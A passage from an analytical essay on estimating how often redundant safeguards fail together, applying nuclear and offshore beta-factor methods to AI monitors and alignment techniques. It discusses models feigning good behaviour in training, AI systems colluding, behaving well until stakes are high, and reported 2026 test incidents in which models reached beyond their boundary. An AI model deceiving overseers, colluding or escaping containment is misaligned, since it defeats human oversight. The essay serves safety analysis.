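Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base action on such probabilities. They concede that no reference class is ever clearly correct and that the difference between AI and other subjects is "a matter of degree, not kind". An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by a tolerable 20 per cent with the choice of past data. The choice is harder for political events. Forecasters considering whether Greece would leave the euro could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Extinction caused by AI is far more unusual, and in their view the proposed reference classes do not help to resolve the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of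 it.

Scientists can estimate how often an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation should occur, even though no one has recorded one. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an impact's energy to its frequency, so they can extrapolate to sizes that nobody has seen. The binomial failure rate model extrapolates from small co-failures to large ones in a similar way, with the weaknesses already described. For AI, however, nobody has established even an approximate relation between the frequency of small failures and that of catastrophic ones.

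One of the essay's readers adds that there is no baseline for the risk of AI catastrophe without safeguards, comparable to the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tried to deflect it, because developers improve the control and reliability of their systems as a normal part of making a product. A probability of catastrophe therefore has little meaning unless it specifies which safeguards are in place, and cases from other technologies cannot supply that information.

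The two sides disagree more about how the estimate should be used than about the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that a reasonable sceptic could accept. Freitas Groff's range fails that test, since its ends differ by a factor of about 1,700 and the answer within it depends on which reference classes are chosen. The range does meet a weaker test, because someone who had assumed that only science fiction supports a risk above one in a million would have to explain why all of these comparisons are wrong.

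Neither position is enough for an engineer to choose a beta. Even an agreed probability of catastrophe would combine how often dangerous demands occur with how often every safeguard fails when one does, and both are unknown. A 1 per cent annual risk could mean one demand a year with a 1 per cent chance of defeating every safeguard, or one demand a century that always defeats them.

### Unknown does not mean high or low

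An interval from 0 to 1 leaves open how great the danger is, and it doesn't make the midpoint a sensible estimate. Some people misread it by concluding from the upper bound of 1 that the danger is great, or from the empty record that it is imaginary.

With no data, an estimate of the annual probability of catastrophe depends heavily on how the estimator chooses to describe ignorance. Someone who treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible expects a catastrophe next year with probability 50 per cent. Someone who is unsure of the order of magnitude, and spreads belief evenly over the powers of ten from one in a million to 1, arrives at an average of about 7 per cent, lower by a factor of seven, with half of the belief below one in a thousand.

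Narayanan and Kapoor make two claims that need separate support. They argue that nobody has a sound method for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe because there is no reference class for it. They also suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because of who makes them. Many AI researchers entered the field because they believed that AI can change the world, and people who already think an AI catastrophe likely may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Such bias could make a forecast worthless without making the danger small. A reader could accept their argument about reference classes and still think the risk is 10 per cent, or one in a million, on other grounds.

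The essay also argues that governments should not restrict AI development, because restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A commenter replies that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. This reply does not refute the argument, since a policy can have harmful effects that are easier to predict than the risk itself. It does bear on the essay's advice to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The commenter asks that such policies also help if the risk is high.

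## Choosing a value when there is no usable history

An engineer without a failure record still has to choose a value for β, because leaving it out of the formula for joint failure means setting it to zero. Several methods provide a value or a limit without data on past co-failures. The safest ones assume almost nothing about how the safeguards are related, but they allow for little benefit from redundancy.

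### Claiming only what the best safeguard achieves

The most cautious choice is β = 1, which makes the joint failure probability equal to p. If the safeguards differ in reliability, the chance that all of them fail cannot exceed the failure probability of the best one, since every joint failure includes a failure of that one. Suppose three monitors miss 1, 5 and 10 per cent of an AI agent's dangerous actions. Together they miss at most 1 per cent, however closely their failures are linked, compared with 0.005 per cent if they failed independently.

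The limit holds only if engineers measured the 1 per cent on actions like those that matter in use. It also excludes any benefit from the second and third monitors, so a developer can't use it to decide whether they are worth having.

A regulator can allow some credit and still set a floor, a joint failure probability below which it accepts no claim. The British nuclear guidance mentioned earlier set the floor for safety-critical software at one failure in 10,000 demands. Any such floor implies a β. For three safeguards that each fail with probability 0.01, a floor of 0.0001 implies a β of about 0.01. For ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1, the same floor implies a β of 0.001, so it is much more lenient for the weaker safeguards.

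ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, advises its inspectors that computer-based safety systems are inherently complex and "not amenable to traditional methods of reliability assessment". It calls for a multi-legged procedure, in which a plant operator presents more than one line of evidence for the system.

### The value that a safety claim needs

Engineers can also start from the target and work backwards. For three safeguards,

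highest acceptable β ≈ (target − p³) / p

Suppose the target is a joint failure probability of 0.00001 for three safeguards, each of which fails with probability 0.01. Coincidence accounts for 0.000001, which leaves 0.000009 for shared causes, so β can be at most about 0.0009. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,300 failures of one safeguard with no co-failures, or about 330,000 demands.

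| Failure probability of each safeguard | Highest acceptable β | Failures needed, none of them shared | Demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.01 | 0.0009 | 3,300 | 330,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 300 | 300,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 29 | 290,000 |

In every row below the first, the number of demands needed stays close to the 300,000 that a direct test of the whole system would take. Estimating β first saves no testing, as is also the case with redundant software versions.

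The required value is still useful, because engineers can compare it with experience elsewhere before testing anything. A β of 0.0009 is about a twentieth of the lowest value that the US reactor data support for pairs of components. A developer who relies on it should be able to explain why these safeguards are so much better separated than reactor pumps. If the safeguards fail once in 1,000 demands, a β of 0.01 meets the same target, which is easier to believe. But the lower failure rate helps only if shared failures are reduced along with independent ones.

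### From a checklist score to β

When engineers cannot count past co-failures, they often grade the system's defences against them. R. A. Humphreys published an influential checklist for this in 1987. The engineer grades eight features from a (worst) to e (best), and each grade carries a weight. β is the sum of the eight weights divided by 50,000. The example below applies the weights, as reproduced by Rausand and Lundteigen, to a hypothetical pair of identical pumps.

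| Feature | Weight at worst | Weight at best | Pumps' grade | Pumps' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 2,400 | 8 | c | 140 |
| Similarity | 1,750 | 6 | a | 1,750 |
| Complexity | 1,750 | 6 | b | 425 |
| Analysis | 1,750 | 6 | c | 100 |
| Procedures | 3,000 | 10 | b | 720 |
| Training | 1,500 | 5 | c | 90 |
| Environmental control | 1,750 | 6 | c | 100 |
| Tests | 1,200 | 4 | b | 290 |
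| Total | 15,100 | 51 | | 3,615 |
| β | 0.30 | 0.001 | | 0.072 |

Similarity contributes almost half of the pumps' score. If the plant replaced one pump with a different design and the grade rose to c, β would fall to 0.039.

Each grade weighs roughly four times as much as the next better one, so the weakest feature dominates. A system with the worst grade for procedures and the best for everything else gets a β of 0.061. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a rival method from the same year in which the strongest feature can dominate instead. The engineer gives each of 19 defences a value between 0 and 1, where 0 is best, and multiplies them. If 18 defences are nearly worthless at 0.99 and one scores 0.1, β is 0.083, because the one good defence outweighs the 18 bad ones. Neither adding nor multiplying follows from a theory of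 how shared causes spread, so the choice between them is itself a judgement.

The IEC 61508 checklist has 37 yes-or-no questions. Twenty concern physical design, such as separation and diversity, and the rest cover analysis, human factors and the environment. Every "yes" adds to a total, and the engineer looks up the β for that total in a table. The table has only a few steps, so adding one defence may not change β. Rausand and Lundteigen also find many of the questions ambiguous, even for designers. They note that the checklist weights diversity heavily, although some industries avoid it because mixed equipment makes maintenance errors more likely.

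Govardhan Rao (2024) points out in *Facilitating β-Factor Estimation for Common Cause Failures of Safety-Related System* that the scores behind the questions come from engineering judgement. The current list dates from 2010 and offers no way to add defences against the shared causes that newer technology brings. An engineer applying it to AI monitors, for example, would find no questions about training data.

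Britain's Unified Partial Method, which analysts use for the advanced gas-cooled reactors, developed from Humphreys' checklist. Rowlands and El-Shanawany (2014) report in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* that its weights came from an analysis of electrical systems and from discussions with engineers. The method is therefore only loosely based on operating experience. It also treats running and standby equipment alike.

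Two studies that Rowlands and El-Shanawany cite did compare the method with data. One found that the method gave significantly higher joint failure probabilities than the multiple Greek letter method with plant data. The other used records of diesel generators and similar systems, and suggested that three of the weights might need adjusting. EDF Energy, which operates the reactors, commissioned a study of alpha factors as a replacement. In the preliminary results, the reactors' own records gave zero for every alpha factor above α₂, the same problem that had led analysts to use a checklist.

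### What offshore records showed

Norwegian researchers found an error in the other direction. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, a report from the research institute SINTEF, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They counted the dangerous failures that had escaped automatic detection, and the raw share in the table is the fraction of these that belonged to co-failures.

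| Equipment | Undetected dangerous failures | Of which in co-failures | Raw share | β the report suggests | β in the 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 24% | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 23% | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 52% | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 22% | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 29% | 15% | 7% |
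| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 29% | 15% | 6% |

Every suggested value is above 10 per cent, the highest that the IEC 61508 checklist can produce for sensors and valves. For a pair of valves with p = 0.01, raising β from 5 to 12 per cent more than doubles the probability that both fail, from 0.00059 to 0.0013.

The raw shares overstate β, because the reviewers counted simultaneous failures with a shared cause even when the components served different safety functions. Hauge and colleagues also discuss a formula that treats every co-failure as a double failure, which can understate β. Some cases were hard to classify. In one, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire, probably because an overhaul of the hydraulic unit that powered them had left air in the lines. Analysts should ideally model that unit separately, like the switchboard described earlier.

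The installations also differed greatly. Some had no co-failures for a given type of equipment and others had an excessive share, so an average of 12 per cent may fit none of them. Hauge and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the field average and adjusting it with a separate checklist for each type of equipment. An engineer who misjudges an answer then distorts an observed average, whereas the older methods derive the whole value from such judgements. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) has since updated the values using much more operating experience.

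### Software that has never run in service

Shorthill and colleagues adapt Humphreys' checklist to software that has no operating data. They widen its range so that β can fall between 0.001 and 0.999, and they give the most weight to the questions of how different the redundant programs are and how different their inputs are. They also let a component belong to several redundant groups, with a separate β for each group.

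An example is a digital system that shuts down a reactor. Eight processors, two in each of four divisions, determine whether a shutdown is necessary. All eight run the same software, but each division has its own sensors. For a failure of all eight, the checklist gives a β of 0.045 for the hardware and 0.429 for the software. For a failure confined to one division, where both processors also share their inputs, it gives 0.123 for the hardware and 0.568 for the software.

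The two software values add up to 0.997, so the method attributes only 0.3 per cent of a processor's software failures to causes that affect it alone. A slightly worse grade for testing would have pushed the sum above 1, the maximum possible, so the analyst would have had to scale the values down. Identical software contributes 0.24 to β however good the other defences are.

Shorthill and colleagues remark that the dominance of shared failures matches their assumptions for a system with little diversity. This match was almost guaranteed because they chose the weights with that expectation. The expectation is reasonable for identical copies of a program, but the example includes no observed failures to compare the result with. The method is better for judging which design's components have more in common than for determining whether β is 0.4 or 0.8.

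A developer could grade two AI monitors in a similar way, by asking whether they use the same underlying model and see the same text. The answers would help compare designs, but no one has calibrated such a score against joint failures of AI monitors.

### Comparing failure modes without frequencies

Engineers can do without a number and ask which conditions would defeat several safeguards at once. Dung and Mai do this for seven techniques meant to make AI systems safe:

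- *Human feedback* trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- *AI feedback* replaces some or all of those people with another model that follows written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong* training has a weaker supervisor teach a more capable model.
- *Debate* has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- *Representation engineering* finds and alters patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
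- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and answers questions but pursues no goals.
- *Amplification* has a person split hard tasks into parts for AI assistants, then trains a stronger model on the combined work.

In the table, "yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
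|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | no | no | no | ? | no | yes | yes |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | no |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | no |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
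| Judging work is no easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit the way companies already build models, but they share five failure conditions, so combining them would protect against few new dangers. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, and Dung and Mai recommend research on combining those two.

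On the same reading, representation engineering and Scientist AI share no conditions, even if both question marks turn out to be "yes". But nobody has shown that the two are compatible, and if developers refuse to pay for Scientist AI, representation engineering would have to work alone.

Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and some entries in their table differ from their discussion. They describe amplification as prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. They also describe Scientist AI as prone to extreme capabilities, where the table has a question mark. If the table matched the discussion, amplification would have four weaknesses instead of two.

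The table contains no probabilities, so β cannot be calculated from it. Suppose each condition has a 0.1 per cent chance of arising and always defeats the techniques marked "yes". Human and AI feedback then have about a 0.5 per cent chance of failing together, and debate and representation engineering about 0.1 per cent. If the last condition instead has a 5 per cent chance of arising, these figures rise to about 5.4 and 5 per cent, and the second pair has almost no advantage. Dung and Mai also require only a non-negligible chance of failure for a "yes", so two techniques with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions.

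The table can rule out some claims of independence. A developer who multiplies the failure probabilities of human feedback and AI feedback has to explain why none of the five shared conditions will arise.

### Asking experts

Experts can supply the missing probabilities, but their estimates can be too low. The petroleum industry's earlier values for β came largely from expert judgement and figures from nuclear plants, and SINTEF's values from offshore field records were two to four times as high.

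Experts also disagree with other skilled forecasters about AI catastrophe. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record on other questions, gave 0.38 per cent. These estimates cover the whole risk, and a question about β alone would be more abstract. No catastrophe has yet occurred that could show which group is better at answering it.

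When experts disagree about β, the estimate depends on how the analyst combines their answers. Suppose five engineers say 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.13, and the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is 0.03. If each engineer is equally likely to be right, the ordinary average gives the correct expected risk, because shared failures rise in proportion to β. Most of that average comes from the engineer who said 0.5, so the analyst should ask that engineer for their reasons before averaging.

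### Assuming the worst about the remaining doubt

Engineers may be willing to say how confident they are that a system meets its target, yet have no idea how bad it would be if it did not. Strigini's airliner example needed such a figure for the bad models. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the need for one by using, of all the prior distributions that fit the engineer's beliefs, the one that gives the worst answer.

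Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure that three safeguards fail together on at most one demand in 100,000. The worst case puts that 90 per cent exactly at q = 0.00001 and the remaining 10 per cent at some higher probability x. After n demands without a joint failure, the expected probability of one on the next demand is

(0.9q(1 − q)ⁿ + 0.1x(1 − x)ⁿ) / (0.9(1 − q)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − x)ⁿ)

The analyst then finds the x that makes this largest. A very high x contributes little after many demands without failure, because with such an x the system would almost certainly have failed already. After 1,000 such demands the worst x is about one in 950, which is high enough to matter but low enough that it could plausibly have caused no failure yet.

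| Demands without a joint failure | Worst case if 90% sure | Worst case if 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.00040 | 0.000047 |
| 1,000 | 0.000049 | 0.000014 |
| 10,000 | 0.000014 | 0.000010 |

A thousand test demands reduce the first engineer's worst case from one in ten to one in 20,000. Without any prior belief, 300,000 demands would be needed, but most of the saving comes from the engineer's 90 per cent confidence, which someone has to justify. As the first row shows, being 90 per cent sure of an excellent system without testing it still leaves a worst-case failure chance of one in ten, because the method allows the other 10 per cent to mean certain failure.

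Harmless tests do not count as demands here. If the concern is that a model behaves well until the stakes are high, the answer stays in the first row.

### Counting accidents that almost happened

A precursor is an event in which some safeguards failed but the accident did not follow. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied precursors since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts enter the failures from an event into the plant's risk model and calculate the probability of damage to the reactor core given those failures. They count the event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

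A regulator can learn this way from dozens of events instead of waiting for a meltdown. If ten events each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in an accident, they add up to 0.1 expected accidents. But calculating those chances requires the common-mode failure parameter, which is the value that was missing. Suppose two of three safeguards have failed and the third normally fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing the third is 1 per cent. If one cause disabled both, and shared causes spread to the third as often as they did in the US reactor data for groups of three, the chance is about 40 per cent. Ten such events would then add up to four expected accidents.

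In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that AI models had reached outside organisations during misconfigured tests. These incidents resemble precursors because a boundary that should have contained the models failed to do so.

If the tests came from one supplier or used the same template, the three disclosures describe one fault that appeared in three places and are little stronger as evidence than a single disclosure. If each company made its own mistake, they are three separate pieces of evidence that such mistakes are common. Either way, they are not a co-failure in the sense used for pumps, because Google's test boundary does not serve as a backup for Anthropic's.

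The redundant group in each test consists of the boundary, the model's own restraint and any person or program watching. When a model crosses an open boundary, at least the first two have failed, possibly because of the same mistake. For example, if the instructions implied that everything within reach was part of the exercise, a model that followed them would have had no reason to stop. An analyst would need to know what each model had been told before choosing 1 per cent, 40 per cent or any other figure for the remaining safeguard.

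The denominator is harder to establish than the cause. If three incidents occurred in a million test runs, 300 of those runs had a faulty boundary, and the task gave the model some reason to go outside in ten of the 300, the incident rate could be three in a million, 1 per cent or 30 per cent, depending on which runs are counted. Only the last figure measures how often a model's restraint fails when the boundary has failed and restraint is needed. To calculate it, companies would have to search their records for misconfigured tests in which nothing happened, which they rarely disclose. A count of incidents alone makes shared failure look more common than it is, as do the reactor reports that omit single failures.

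Even a good denominator would not be enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can estimate the probability of core damage after a pump fails because it has a risk model for each plant. Nobody has a comparable model for estimating how likely a misconfigured test is to lead to a catastrophe. AI companies can still use the incidents to learn which safeguards tend to fail together, and they could do that much sooner if they recorded the uneventful cases in the same form.

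### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these methods end in a number that holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small probabilities this condition can matter more than the number. An argument may fail because its theory is wrong, because its model leaves something out or because someone miscalculated. If A means that the argument is sound, the probability of a catastrophe X is

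P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety case normally reports only P(X | A). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg use the safety assessments for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, to show how much the second term can matter.

Suppose a developer calculates that three safeguards fail together with probability 0.00001, and that the argument behind that figure has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious mistake. If it does, assume β = 1, so that the safeguards fail together with probability 0.01. The total probability of joint failure is then about 0.00011, eleven times the reported figure, and over 90 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The developer would have to be 99.9 per cent sure of the argument to reduce that contribution to 0.00001.

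An allowance of one per cent is not pessimistic, because the published record on β includes a table with a missing factor of two and a prior distribution that differed for years from the one in the software, even though specialists had checked both.

Repeating the same calculation more carefully can catch arithmetic errors but not a wrong theory. A second argument helps if it rests on different assumptions, but if two arguments take β from the same checklist, an error in the checklist can make both wrong. In the example, the single-safeguard limit keeps the total near one in 10,000 even though the argument for independence may be wrong.
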